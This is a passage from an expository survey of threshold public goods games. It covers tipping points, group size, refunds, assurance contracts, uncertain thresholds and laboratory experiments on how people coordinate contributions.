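Contributing can persist under both low and high thresholds, but the thresholds differ greatly in how many households end up paying and how many starting points lead there. At m = 2, only about 26 per cent of households pay once the population has settled, but any starting share above 10 per cent leads to that outcome, which covers 90 per cent of possible starting points. At m = 7, everybody pays, but only 16 per cent of starting points lead there.

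De Jaegher shows that the stable share of contributors at threshold m equals one minus the tipping point at threshold n − m + 1. Since 26 per cent contribute at m = 2, 26 per cent of starting points lead to success at m = 6. In this game, people facing a high threshold are pivotal only when most of the others already contribute, which makes cooperation both hard to start and widespread once established.

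The best threshold then depends on the starting share of contributors. If every starting share is equally likely, the average payoff is 0.65 at m = 1, about 0.43 at m = 2, 0.14 at m = 6 and 0.10 at m = 7. De Jaegher uses this assumption to measure how likely cooperation is to evolve, but it makes high thresholds look better than they are for new projects, which usually start with hardly any contributors. If an organiser can raise the share above 84 per cent by other means, such as collecting promises at a meeting, m = 7 is at least as good as any lower threshold and the light is certain to be provided.

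An organiser who sets m higher than the work requires also collects unnecessary fees. If two fees cover the light, choosing two households to pay would give the seven households an average payoff of 0.90, more than they get at any threshold in the table.

The U-shape depends on the payoff function. In the public goods example, a pivotal player's return grows enough with m to outweigh the lower chance of being pivotal, and in the snowdrift game a higher threshold spreads the cost over more people. An intermediate threshold is therefore a bad choice mainly when extra contributors neither increase the benefit nor reduce each other's costs.

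De Jaegher notes that simulations of structured populations, where players meet the same neighbours, show the opposite pattern, with the most cooperation at intermediate thresholds. This is probably because contributors gain most from having other contributors nearby when the threshold is neither trivial nor out of reach.

The pattern of tipping points and stable states also appears when players choose how much to give, not just whether to give. In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025), the benefit rises steeply, but not instantly, around a threshold. With a low threshold, the population settles at one stable level of giving. With an intermediate threshold, there is also an unstable level, from which giving moves away in either direction. With a high threshold, only the unstable level remains. These three cases correspond to m = 1, 1 < m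 < n, and m = n in the yes-or-no game.

### A larger group with the same minimum

Group size matters as much as the minimum, m, and its effect depends on how m changes as the group grows. Palfrey and Rosenthal's threshold may stay at four payers regardless of the number of houses, as when the light has a fixed price. It may be a fixed proportion of the group, as when 80 per cent must agree. Or the organiser may tolerate a fixed number of free riders, so that m rises by one with each person added.

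The following figures use a fee of 0.2 and start from a group of five with m = 4.

| Rule | n | m | Tipping point | Stable share | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 5 | 4 | 45% | 94% | 97% | 0.78 |
| Four payers | 10 | 4 | 22% | 46% | 76% | 0.67 |
| Four payers | 20 | 4 | 11% | 22% | 65% | 0.61 |
| 80 per cent | 10 | 8 | 64% | 89% | 90% | 0.73 |
| 80 per cent | 20 | 16 | 75% | 83% | 75% | 0.58 |
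| One free rider | 10 | 9 | 73% | 97% | 97% | 0.78 |
| One free rider | 20 | 19 | 87% | 99% | 97% | 0.77 |

If the minimum stays at four, a larger group has more potential contributors, but each is less likely to contribute. Nöldeke and Peña proved that the second effect is always stronger. For any fixed threshold between 1 and n, both the chance of success and the average payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium fall as the group grows. They present this as support for the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups do less to further their common interests. An earlier analysis had called the effect of group size on the chance of success indeterminate, which is correct for the equilibrium at the tipping point but not for the stable one.

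The chance of success need not fall to zero as the group grows without limit. The number of payers approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times something happens when very many people each do it with a tiny probability. In the example with four payers, each household's probability of paying tends to zero, but the average number of payers tends to 3.9 and the chance of success to 55 per cent. Palfrey and Rosenthal had remarked that equilibria in which players randomise "disappear" in large groups, which is true of each player's probability of paying but not of the benefit.

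With a threshold of four contributors (m = 4), contributing can persist in groups of any size only if the fee is below about 0.22. At a fee of 0.35, it can persist in a group of five, where the highest pivot probability is 0.42, but not in a group of six, where it is 0.346. With a threshold of six and a fee of 0.2, Nöldeke and Peña find that contributing collapses once the group has more than 22 members.

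Nöldeke and Peña show that when the fee is below a certain level, about 0.09 for m = 4, the expected number of payers eventually rises with group size. Larger groups then spend more in total but succeed less often. Above that level, the expected number of payers eventually falls.

When the minimum number of contributors is fixed, small groups do best, provided they are large enough to reach it. Károlyi and Scheuring, in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, apply this to populations whose density varies, such as bacteria that release an enzyme others can use. As density falls, fewer individuals interact at once and the share of contributors rises, eventually to 100 per cent. Below a critical density, contributing abruptly disappears. They also found that weak fluctuations in density favour contributing and strong ones suppress it.

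The conclusion can change when players know only their own costs and benefits. Nöldeke and Peña point to a version of the volunteer's dilemma with this feature. A larger group is then more likely to include someone with a low cost of volunteering, and average payoffs rise with group size.

### Thresholds that grow with the group

As groups grow, contributing becomes harder to sustain under a fixed proportion than under a fixed number. At 80 per cent and a fee of 0.2, a group of 20 can still sustain contributing, but a group of 25 cannot, because the chance that exactly 19 of the other 24 pay never reaches 0.2. Palfrey and Rosenthal considered this case, and Nöldeke and Peña confirm that, whatever the fee, some group size is too large to sustain contributing.

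If the organiser instead tolerates a fixed number of free riders, the number of contributors required grows with the group. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) gives the example of a hacker who looks for employees who have ignored security instructions and attacks an organisation only if it has enough open entry points. A firm is safe as long as no more than a certain number of its staff are careless.

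Under this rule, the stable share of contributors rises with group size and approaches 100 per cent. The average payoff still falls, though only slightly in the example above, and the chance of success can rise or fall. But the stable share is hard to reach. In a group of twenty that tolerates one free rider, the tipping point is 87 per cent, and Peña and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. Large groups of this kind can work very well once nearly everyone contributes, but cooperation can collapse after a small drop in contributors, and such groups would hardly ever form by chance.

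### Group size when the same people meet again

Repetition can make a medium-sized group best. In Wang and Zudenkova's repeated game, members can contribute only in some rounds. In a larger group, free riding is more tempting because somebody else is more likely to contribute, so a refusal is less likely to trigger punishment. But cooperation is also more valuable, because when one member cannot contribute, it is more likely that another can.

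Take again a file worth 2 to a member who lacks it, which costs 0.25 to share, but suppose that each member has it only one time in five. If a round without a file ends cooperation for good, the required discount factor δ is:

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest δ | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Two members can rarely help each other, and in a group of twenty a refusal almost never has consequences. Five is the best size here. Wang and Zudenkova show that adding members to a small group does not always improve cooperation at first. If members are usually able to contribute and the cost is low, each additional member makes cooperation harder from the start. They suggest the trade-off may explain why some online communities close their membership or begin to charge fees once they become popular.

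In their model, the chance that a refusal triggers punishment is the pivot probability for m = 1, with x replaced by the share of members able to contribute. In the group of twenty it is 1.4 per cent. By the same formula, a threshold of 4 would raise it to 22 per cent, which would make free riding riskier. But fewer than four members would have the file in 41 per cent of rounds, so the group would fail that often even if nobody refused, compared with about 1 per cent of rounds at a threshold of 1.

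### Returning contributions after a failure

Suppose the electrician promises to give all the money back if fewer than m households pay. A household that pays in vain then loses nothing, and the average gain from paying becomes

(1 − c) × Pr(exactly m − 1 others pay) − c × Pr(m or more others pay).

When payers are rare, it is much more likely that exactly m − 1 others pay than that m or more do, so the first term outweighs the second. Paying therefore spreads from any positive share, however small. If m is below n, the share of payers settles at a single stable value, where the expected gain from being pivotal equals the expected loss from paying unnecessarily. If m = n, nobody can pay unnecessarily, so the share rises to 100 per cent.

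Zero contribution is still an equilibrium, but only a weak one. If m is at least 2 and nobody else will ever pay, a household gets 0 whether or not it pays, so it has no reason to switch. But the slightest chance that enough others will pay makes paying the better choice.

For the lane of seven houses with a fee of 0.35, refunds have these effects:

| m | Payers without refunds | Payers with refunds | Success without refunds | Success with refunds | Payoff with refunds |
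|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 71% | 71% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 57% | 66% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 44% | 0 | 66% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 59% | 0 | 69% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0 | 75% | 0 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90% | 92% | 86% | 89% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |

Refunds help most where the threshold did the most harm. At m = 4, they raise the share of payers from zero to about 59 per cent, and the lane gets its light about 69 per cent of the time. At m = 6 and m = 7, they hardly change the final outcome, but they remove the tipping points of 74 and 84 per cent, which were the main argument against a high threshold.

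Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that for every equilibrium without refunds in which players randomise, there is one with refunds and a higher expected number of contributors. Refunds also add pure-strategy equilibria in which too few players contribute to reach the threshold. At m = 4, two households may pay and get their money back every time, and no household has a reason to change, because the threshold would still not be met if one of them stopped paying or a third joined. Such a state does not last in a population whose behaviour varies even a little.

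The running examples respond in the same way. In the public goods game at m = 4, contributing no longer dies out among random strangers, because it is a loss only when four others already contribute. The population settles at 80 per cent contributors, and groups succeed 74 per cent of the time. In the snowdrift game at m = 4, the stable share stays at 97 per cent, but the tipping point at 46 per cent disappears.

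Refunds leave only the temptation to let others pay, which grows with group size. With a threshold of m = 4, a fee of 0.35 and refunds, a group of five has an 89 per cent chance of success, compared with 69 per cent for a group of seven. Nöldeke and Peña proved that, under refunds, success and payoffs fall with group size when costs are low. Whether this holds at every cost is an open question.

### Assurance contracts

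In an assurance contract, people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. The main theoretical case for such contracts comes from Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), in which each person can give any amount. In their example, also a streetlight, the collector buys the light if the gifts cover its cost and otherwise returns everyone's money.

Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Any pair of gifts that adds up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, is a Nash equilibrium, because if either neighbour gave less the light would not be funded, and giving more would bring no benefit. It is also an equilibrium for neither to give anything, because either neighbour would then have to pay the whole cost of 1 to get a light worth only 0.6 to them.

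Bagnoli and Lipman exclude such failures by requiring that people never choose a dominated gift, meaning one for which some other gift is never worse and sometimes better. They also require that people's choices still be sensible if others occasionally make mistakes. With refunds, giving more than 0.6 is dominated, so each neighbour knows that the other will give at most 0.6. A gift below 0.4 could then never complete the sum, so it is dominated too. Both neighbours therefore give at least 0.4, and in the remaining equilibria the gifts add up to 1.

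They prove that the remaining outcomes are exactly the core of the economy, meaning the outcomes that no group of people could improve on by making separate arrangements with their own money. If the light is worth more in total than it costs, every outcome in the core includes the light. The result holds whether the collector keeps any surplus or returns it under any rule in which giving an extra dollar never increases a person's refund by more than a dollar.

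Adjustable gifts explain the contrast with the 69 per cent success rate on the lane of seven houses. A household that can pay only a fixed fee or nothing cannot make up a small shortfall, and without assigned roles, sometimes three of the seven households pay and sometimes six. In Bagnoli and Lipman's game, players know exactly what the others will give and fill the gap. However, many divisions of the cost remain possible, and the theorem does not determine which one people will settle on.

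It requires everybody to know what the light is worth to everybody else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. They expect people with less information to give too little, since each would weigh the saving from a smaller gift against a lower chance of getting the light. With a single light, slight uncertainty does little harm because the efficient equilibria are robust to small changes.

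The result also depends on the project being all-or-nothing. Suppose that two neighbours each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light is worth buying because it adds 1.4 in value and 1.3 in cost. But if the gifts add up to 2.3, at least one neighbour gives 1 or more. That neighbour can give 1 less, lose only the second light, and gain 0.3, so a single collection has no equilibrium in which both lights are bought.

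Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time. If a round falls short, the organiser refunds that round's money and stops collecting, so a small cut in one person's gift again loses a whole light. They need a stricter notion of equilibrium to prove that the sequence works. The example shows why an organiser may prefer one indivisible target to a series of partial ones, because a person who can make the project slightly smaller by giving less will do so if they save more than they lose.

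### Paying people for a failed collection

A refund makes a failed pledge free, but it gives no reason to be the first to pledge. Some designers therefore add a refund bonus, which a sponsor pays to contributors if the collection fails. In the game with fixed fees, any bonus makes a lone payer better off than someone who does not pay, so zero contribution is no longer even a weak equilibrium.

*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) states the theorem for contributors who choose how much to give. If the collection fails, the sponsor divides a budget B among contributors in proportion to their gifts. If B is positive and no larger than the project's total value minus its cost, then in every pure-strategy equilibrium gifts add up to exactly the target, and no one gives more than their own valuation multiplied by target/(B + target).

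The light's total value to the two neighbours exceeds its cost by 0.2, so the bonus B can be at most 0.2. With a bonus of 0.1, neither gives more than 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. A neighbour who gives that much gains 0.055 from the light and would receive a bonus of the same amount if the collection failed. The bonus narrows the range of possible gifts from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.455–0.545. At a bonus of 0.2, each must pay exactly half. Above 0.2, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, because however they split the cost, at least one of them would rather the collection failed and take the bonus.

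The theorem assumes that everyone gives at the same moment, but crowdfunding campaigns run for weeks. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) objects that the bonus does not depend on when a person gives. Contributors therefore wait until just before the deadline, hoping that others will give enough without them, and the project can fail in the last-minute rush. One remedy is to make the bonus depend on when a person gives as well as how much. A sponsor must also be willing to risk the money, and needs a fair idea of what the project is worth to people to keep the bonus below the limit.

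### A minimum that nobody knows exactly

People often have to decide whether to contribute before they know how many contributors will be enough. Residents do not know how many requests it takes before a city installs a traffic signal, and conspirators do not know how large a faction will bring down a dictator. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) uses both examples and studies a game in which players know only the probability of each possible threshold. The benefit is fixed, each player either contributes or does not, and there are no refunds.

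If C people contribute, each contributor is pivotal if the threshold is exactly C, and each non-contributor would be pivotal if it is exactly C + 1. This is an equilibrium when the probability of a threshold of C is at least the cost c and the probability of a threshold of C + 1 is at most c. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium if the chance that a single contribution is enough is at most c, so an unknown threshold can remove this equilibrium if people think the chance is higher.

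Suppose the seven households know that the light takes four fees on average. In one case the number is certainly 4. In another it is 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. In a third it ranges from 2 to 6, with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. Besides the equilibrium in which nobody pays, which exists in all three, the number of payers in equilibrium is:

| Fee | Threshold certainly 4 | Threshold 3 to 5 | Threshold 2 to 6 |
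|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 0.60 | 4 | none | none |

Uncertainty about the threshold strengthens the incentive to pay when the fee is low and weakens it when the fee is high. A fifth household would waste its money if the threshold were known to be 4, but with a 25 per cent chance that the threshold is 5, it should pay any fee below 0.25. The fourth payer is certain to be pivotal when the threshold is known, but has only a 40 per cent chance of being pivotal when the possible thresholds are widely spread, which does not justify a fee of 0.45.

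McBride proves this pattern for distributions with a single peak. If the distribution widens around the same average and the largest possible threshold does not exceed the group size, contributions do not fall when the cost is low enough relative to the benefit. If the widening also lowers the peak, contributions do not rise when the cost is high enough. The group-size condition matters because a higher chance of an unreachable threshold gives nobody a reason to contribute.

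The same happens among households that cannot assign roles. When the threshold is uncertain, the pivot probability is an average of the curves for the possible thresholds, which is lower in the middle and higher at the edges than the curve for m = 4 alone. Replacing a known threshold of 4 with an uncertain one between 3 and 5 raises the stable share of payers from 84 to 87 per cent at a fee of 0.05. It lowers the share from 63 to 60 per cent at a fee of 0.25, and from 56 per cent to zero at 0.30.

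A group with more contributors is not necessarily better off. At a fee of 0.15, the seven households have a total payoff of 6.40 when they know that four payers are enough. When they know only that the threshold lies between 3 and 5, five of them pay and the total is 6.25. They get the light in both cases, but under uncertainty they make extra payments to guarantee it, which may turn out to be unnecessary.

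They can also buy too little. With a threshold between 3 and 5 and a fee of 0.35, four households pay and succeed 75 per cent of the time. A fifth fee would make success certain, adding 0.25 for each of the seven households, or 1.75 in all, but no household gains by paying 0.35 for its own 0.25. McBride shows that this shortfall arises whenever the next contributor's chance of being pivotal lies between c/n and c. It cannot happen when the threshold is certain, because having exactly m contributors is then both an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. Risk aversion makes the problem worse for uncertain projects with low chances of success, since people worry more about paying for a project that fails and less about paying for a light they would have had anyway.

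Letting people choose the size of their gift is less certain to solve the problem. McBride argues that contributions would then cover every threshold the group can afford, because a small enough gift costs almost nothing. But the chance that a gift makes the difference shrinks in proportion to its cost, so someone who would not give a whole coin may not give a tenth of one either. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990), which analyses adjustable gifts directly, finds that in many cases people give too little in every Nash equilibrium. For some distributions of the good's cost, even the slightest uncertainty causes this, and with enough uncertainty it always happens.

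Refunds do not fully solve the problem either. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2010) study refunds when the threshold, set by the good's cost, is uncertain and each person knows only their own valuation. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty leaves a single equilibrium, whereas models with a known threshold and private valuations generally have several. Barbieri and Malueg show that this equilibrium is still inefficient, because a different set of rules could make people better off even if valuations remained private.

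## What people and artificial agents do in threshold games

An organiser who knows the theory still has to guess which equilibrium, if any, a real group will reach. Since the late 1970s, economists and psychologists have studied this by paying people to play threshold games in the laboratory. Some of these games require at least m contributors, like the games analysed so far. In others, players choose how much to give, and their contributions must reach a minimum total. Players can reach a total by giving equal amounts, without deciding who need not contribute, so these experiments are weaker evidence on whether a group can pick m contributors out of n.

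Players do seem to reach a threshold more easily when they can give any sum. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999), groups whose members could give any part of their money contributed significantly more, and found it easier to reach the threshold, than groups whose members had to give all or nothing. Feige (2016), who reviews this literature in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, cautions that the 28 groups compared also differed in refunds, the value of the good and the number of rounds. Two groups that differed in little besides the contribution rule each succeeded in 3 of 14 rounds.

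### Games with and without a threshold

A high enough threshold adds equilibria in which some players contribute but keeps the one in which nobody does, so we would expect it to raise contributions in some groups but not in others.

*Steady steps versus sudden shifts* (Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf, 2021) compared the two kinds of game directly. The experiment put 120 people at the University of British Columbia in groups of three, which were reshuffled every ten rounds. Each player ran an imaginary company beside a lake and had to dispose of units of pollution, 30 in the simplest version. Treating a unit cost the company $1 million, and dumping it in the lake cost nothing directly.

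Without a threshold, every dumped unit cost the group $2 million, which the three companies shared equally. Dumping a unit therefore saved a company $1 million and cost it only $0.67 million. With a threshold, the group paid $180 million if it dumped more than 45 of its 90 units, and otherwise paid nothing. The minimum was therefore a group total of 45 treated units, which the companies could meet by treating 15 each.

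Players with equal amounts of pollution treated about 12 per cent of it without a threshold and about 35 per cent with one. The threshold groups needed to treat half of their pollution, and by the study's regression estimates they did so in about half of all rounds.

The threshold is not the only possible cause of this large difference. Treating 45 units saved a group the whole $180 million in the threshold game but only $90 million in the other. If each company treated 15 units, each company's total cost was $15 million with a threshold and $45 million without one. In the public goods and snowdrift games of the earlier sections, a threshold only takes benefits away from groups that fall short. Here it also made partial cooperation much more rewarding, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding a minimum to an otherwise identical game.

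Kas and colleagues considered two explanations for why a threshold might help. Players might treat more units when their own contribution decides the outcome, or they might take the threshold as a guide to a fair share. The data supported only the first. In the threshold game, players were 9 percentage points more likely to treat more than half of their units after a round in which doing so would have saved the group. Without a threshold, the increase was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If players had taken the threshold as a guide to a fair share, contributions within a group should have been more alike in the threshold game, and they were not.

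A follow-up with 129 people used only threshold games. Some groups faced a minimum that three players could not split equally in whole numbers, and in some groups the companies had different amounts of pollution. Neither change affected average cooperation, which stayed at about 36 per cent. In the first experiment, cooperation in threshold groups with unequal amounts had collapsed over time, so the evidence on inequality is mixed.

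Older comparisons are less favourable to thresholds. Feige describes experiments by Marwell and Ames from 1979 and 1980 in which adding a threshold had no significant effect on average contributions. The players saw the threshold only as an entry in a payoff table, and they still earned some return if they fell short of it. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) found higher contributions in some of their threshold games. Even without refunds, groups that settled on reaching the minimum gave consistently more than groups in the ordinary game, while contributions in other groups drifted to zero. This split is roughly what two stable equilibria would produce, and it means that an average over all groups describes few of them.

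Croson and Marks (1999), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, asked which threshold games attract more contributions. They describe each game by its step return, the value of the good to the whole group divided by the cost of providing it. In the running public goods example the step return is 2, because four coins become eight. In the snowdrift example it is 10, because a job that costs 1 brings five drivers a benefit of 2 each.

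Croson and Marks combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and then ran their own with low, medium and high step returns. People contributed more when the step return was higher. This agrees with the theory, in which players need less confidence in each other when success is worth more to them. Their own experiment had only four groups for each step return.

According to Feige's summary of the meta-analysis, groups succeeded significantly more often with refunds and with communication, and less often when they were larger or when players had to give all or nothing. The height of the threshold relative to the players' money had no significant effect. The result for communication rests on just two versions of one experiment, by van de Kragt and colleagues.

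### Do groups settle on exactly m contributors?

*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) is the most direct test of the equilibria with exactly m contributors. Each member of a small group received a fixed amount of money to keep or contribute, and the group got the public good only if a specified number of people contributed.

Without discussion, 35 per cent of groups had too few contributors, and slightly over half of the successful groups had more than they needed. A little under a third of all groups therefore had exactly the required number. One would expect roughly these mistakes from people who know how many of them should contribute but not which ones.

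Groups that could talk beforehand always got the good, and at close to the lowest possible cost. They organised themselves by working out how many contributors they needed and naming who would contribute. Van de Kragt and colleagues call these people a minimal contributing set. Each member knows that the good depends on their contribution, and that the other members are in the same position. Players in these groups also reported less conflict about what was right and felt that contributing was less risky.

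The agreement needs no enforcement because every member of the set is pivotal. Van de Kragt and colleagues thought larger groups would have more trouble, because one unreasonable member can spoil the plan.

More limited kinds of communication have helped less. Feige describes an experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal, published in 1991, in which players could only signal whether they meant to contribute. Players took account of each other's signals, but groups did about as well without signalling. Players can learn from these signals that too many or too few people intend to contribute, but they still have to guess who will change their mind.

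Group size matters most when everybody has to contribute. Feltovich and Grossman had each group play such a game once, without refunds. According to Spiller and Bolle, 37 to 45 per cent of players contributed when they could not communicate, whether the group had two members or seven. If each player independently has a 40 per cent chance of contributing, both members of a pair contribute 16 per cent of the time, but all seven members of a larger group do so only about once in 600 attempts. Feige adds that communication became less effective as the groups grew.

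### Raising m from one to four

Few experimenters have varied the threshold across its whole range while keeping the group size fixed. Spiller and Bolle did so with groups of four and thresholds of one to four people. They used the game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs, without refunds.

Players came to the laboratory in sessions of eight and played eight rounds at every threshold, with a new random group in each round. They learned afterwards how many had contributed but not who. Nobody could build a reputation, so the design resembles the model of drivers who meet at random and copy successful behaviour.

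In one version, with 80 players, every player's cost was 40 per cent of the benefit. In another, with 144 players, the four members of each group had slightly different costs, from 22.5 to 30 per cent of the benefit. In a third, with 128 players, the costs ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The table gives the average share of contributors in each version and compares the 40 per cent version with its best symmetric equilibrium. The success rates can be calculated from the contribution rates if the members of a newly formed group decide independently.

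| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted contributors, cost 40% | 26% | 46% | 78% | 100% |
| Actual contributors, cost 40% | 36% | 53% | 62% | 78% |
| Actual contributors, costs 22.5–30% | 37% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| Actual contributors, costs 10–40% | 38% | 55% | 77% | 93% |
| Predicted success, cost 40% | 71% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| Implied success, cost 40% | 83% | 72% | 51% | 36% |
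| Implied success, costs 22.5–30% | 85% | 77% | 66% | 83% |
| Implied success, costs 10–40% | 88% | 78% | 78% | 75% |

In all three versions, more people contributed each time the threshold rose. Many game theorists would have expected the opposite, because a high threshold makes contributing riskier. Risk dominance, a standard theory, predicts that players choose the equilibrium that is safer when they are unsure what others will do, which here means that nobody contributes at thresholds above 1. That prediction was badly wrong at m = 4, where between 78 and 96 per cent of players contributed.

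The number of contributors did not always rise enough to meet a higher threshold. When the cost was 40 per cent of the benefit, 78 per cent of players contributed at m = 4, but all four members of a group did so only about 36 per cent of the time. At the lower costs of the second version, 96 per cent contributed and groups succeeded about 83 per cent of the time. An organiser who sees a high minimum bring in more contributors could easily miss that it also causes more groups to fail.

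People in the 40 per cent version contributed more often than in the symmetric equilibrium at m = 1 and m = 2, and less often at m = 3 and m = 4. At m = 1, the chance that none of the other three contributed was 0.64³, or 26 per cent, so contributing returned less than its cost of 40. At m = 2, a player was pivotal 36 per cent of the time, which was still not enough to cover the cost. At m = 3 and m = 4, a player was pivotal 44 and 47 per cent of the time, so contributing was profitable. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have free ridden at the two lower thresholds and contributed at the two higher ones.

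Contributions at m = 4 increased with experience. They were higher when players faced that threshold in the second half of a session than in the first. In the copying model, contributions would also rise in a population above the tipping point of 74 per cent.

These games cannot test De Jaegher's prediction that intermediate thresholds make contributing die out in costlier projects, because none of the costs was above 40. In a group of four, a player's chance of being pivotal at m = 2 or m = 3 can be as high as 44 per cent.

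### Who contributes

Players with the same costs differed far more than a symmetric equilibrium allows. Over eight rounds at a given threshold, 26 per cent contributed every time and 14 per cent never did. In nearly every game, Spiller and Bolle rejected the hypothesis that players of the same type behaved identically, even where the average was close to the prediction. Some people seem to have taken on a role, although they had no way to agree on one.

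Players used the differences in costs as a clue to who should contribute. At m = 1, in the version with the widest range of costs, the player with the lowest cost contributed 68 per cent of the time and the other three between 23 and 34 per cent. The equilibrium in which everyone randomises predicts the reverse, that players with higher costs contribute more often, because each player's probability of contributing must make the others indifferent between contributing and not contributing. With costs from 22.5 to 30 per cent, it predicts that at m = 1 the player with the lowest cost contributes 26 per cent of the time and the player with the highest cost 44 per cent. The observed rates were 39 and 25 per cent.

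Being pivotal in one round also multiplied a player's odds of contributing in the next by about two and a half. This is surprising because the next group consisted of different people. Perhaps players took one close result as a sign of how many people in the room were contributing, or perhaps they felt more responsible after a round whose outcome had depended on them.

Bolle and Spiller (2016) analysed eight of these games earlier, in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, and tried to explain all the choices as a mixture of several types of play. The symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff accounted for 49 per cent of the choices, while play that maximises the group's total income, with exactly m contributors in fixed roles, accounted for none. As one would expect, strangers who meet for a single round at a time do not reach the equilibria that need roles.

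Four of the eight games reversed the framing, so that players gained from an action that harmed everyone if too many of them took it. Behaviour was almost a mirror image of that in the original games. In ordinary public goods games, people usually cooperate less when experimenters describe the task as avoiding harm, so behaviour in threshold games may be less sensitive to wording.

### Playing again with the same people

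In theory, fixed groups have an advantage because their members can punish free riding and take turns contributing. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994), in *Repeated Play, Cooperation and Coordination*, tested whether people use these opportunities in a game with a minimum number of contributors. Each player knew only their own cost of contributing, and players in the repeated games discounted future rounds. Players cooperated more in repeated games than in one-shot games, by an amount that depended on how well they could monitor each other, the size of the group and how costs were distributed.

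The effect of monitoring fits the theory, in which players cannot punish what they do not see. But repetition with the same partners does not always help cooperation. In an experiment by Sonnemans and colleagues, groups of five played 20 rounds with fixed partners and a threshold of three, and cooperation declined over time when the game was about preventing harm. Spiller and Bolle contrast this with their own results, in which cooperation grew slightly in groups of changing strangers.

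The clearest evidence on taking turns comes from Riyanto and Roy, who found perfect rotation in most groups with equal costs when one (m = 1) or two (m = 2) of the three members had to contribute. Groups with equal costs got the good in 93 per cent of rounds at m = 1 and 91 per cent at m = 2, and had exactly the required number of contributors in 87 and 89 per cent. They did far better than the groups of van de Kragt and colleagues did without talking.

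Repetition is only part of the reason. Riyanto and Roy's players also saw each other contribute during the round and could keep their own token once enough others had contributed. Feige notes similar results from experiments in which players contribute one after another, so the last to move face no uncertainty.

Before the main game, Riyanto and Roy had their 231 participants play an ordinary public goods game once, in different groups, and classified some as free riders based on how they responded to others' contributions. Among groups with equal costs, 11 of the 13 without a free rider took perfect turns, compared with 6 of the 13 with at least one. Rotation at m = 2 is an equilibrium of every round, so in theory even a selfish player should go along with it. The difference may arise because free riders find it harder to settle into a pattern that requires them to go first.

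When costs varied from round to round and everyone could see them, the players with the lowest costs contributed in over 90 per cent of the rounds that had exactly the required number of contributors. Groups did worse when players knew only their own costs, particularly at m = 2, where they got the good in only 78 per cent of rounds and had exactly two contributors in 68 per cent. People who knew everyone's costs tended to wait until late in the round, while those who knew only their own often contributed within a few seconds, perhaps to signal that they were willing rather than risk getting nothing.

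### Thresholds that rise or fall over time

An organiser who plans several projects might start with an easy one. Asher, Casaburi and colleagues (2008), in *One Step at a Time*, had fixed groups of four play ten rounds. Each round, every player received 25 points and could give any number of them to a common pot. If the pot reached the threshold, each player got back 0.4 points for every point in it, the same return as in the running public goods example. Otherwise, the contributions were lost.

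The threshold was a sum of points. It rose from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 in one version of the game, fell from 100 to 10 in another, and stayed at 55 in a third. Everyone played all three versions, in different orders and with new partners each time.

Contributing nothing is only one of the equilibria at each threshold, although Asher and colleagues state that standard theory predicts it. If four players split a threshold of T points equally, each ends the round with 25 − T/4 + 0.4T = 25 + 0.15T points. A player who gives less makes the group fail and ends with at most 25. Reaching the threshold by equal shares is therefore an equilibrium for every T from 10 to 100, and the sequence should make no difference to a group that coordinates on it.

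Whether thresholds rose or fell made a large difference in the middle of the range. At a threshold of 60, groups with rising thresholds succeeded nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for groups with falling thresholds. The two kinds of group hardly differed at the lowest and highest thresholds. In the first ten rounds, before anyone had played another version, groups with rising thresholds were 26 percentage points more likely to succeed in a given round.

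The results of Asher and colleagues fit better with the idea that early failure destroys trust than with their suggestion that early success builds it. In the first ten rounds, players facing rising thresholds earned no more at 50 and 60 points than players whose threshold had been 55 all along. The groups with falling thresholds did badly. They had started at 100, where everybody has to give everything, and their contributions dropped sharply after the first failure.

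The experience also carried over to new partners for a while. In the first three rounds at a threshold of 55, people who had played with rising thresholds gave about 50% more than people who had played with falling ones. At first they earned less than these more cautious players, because their new groups often still fell short. Asher and colleagues warn that their sample was small, and many of the differences at single thresholds are not statistically significant. Still, starting with an ambitious minimum looks like a poor choice for a group that will meet again.

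### Refunds in the laboratory

The experiments that Feige reviews mostly confirm that refunds help groups reach a threshold. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) found that refunds raised the success rate in a single-round game that required a minimum number of contributors. In the experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, the threshold was a total contribution rather than a number of contributors. Some groups without refunds ended up contributing nothing, but no group with full refunds did.

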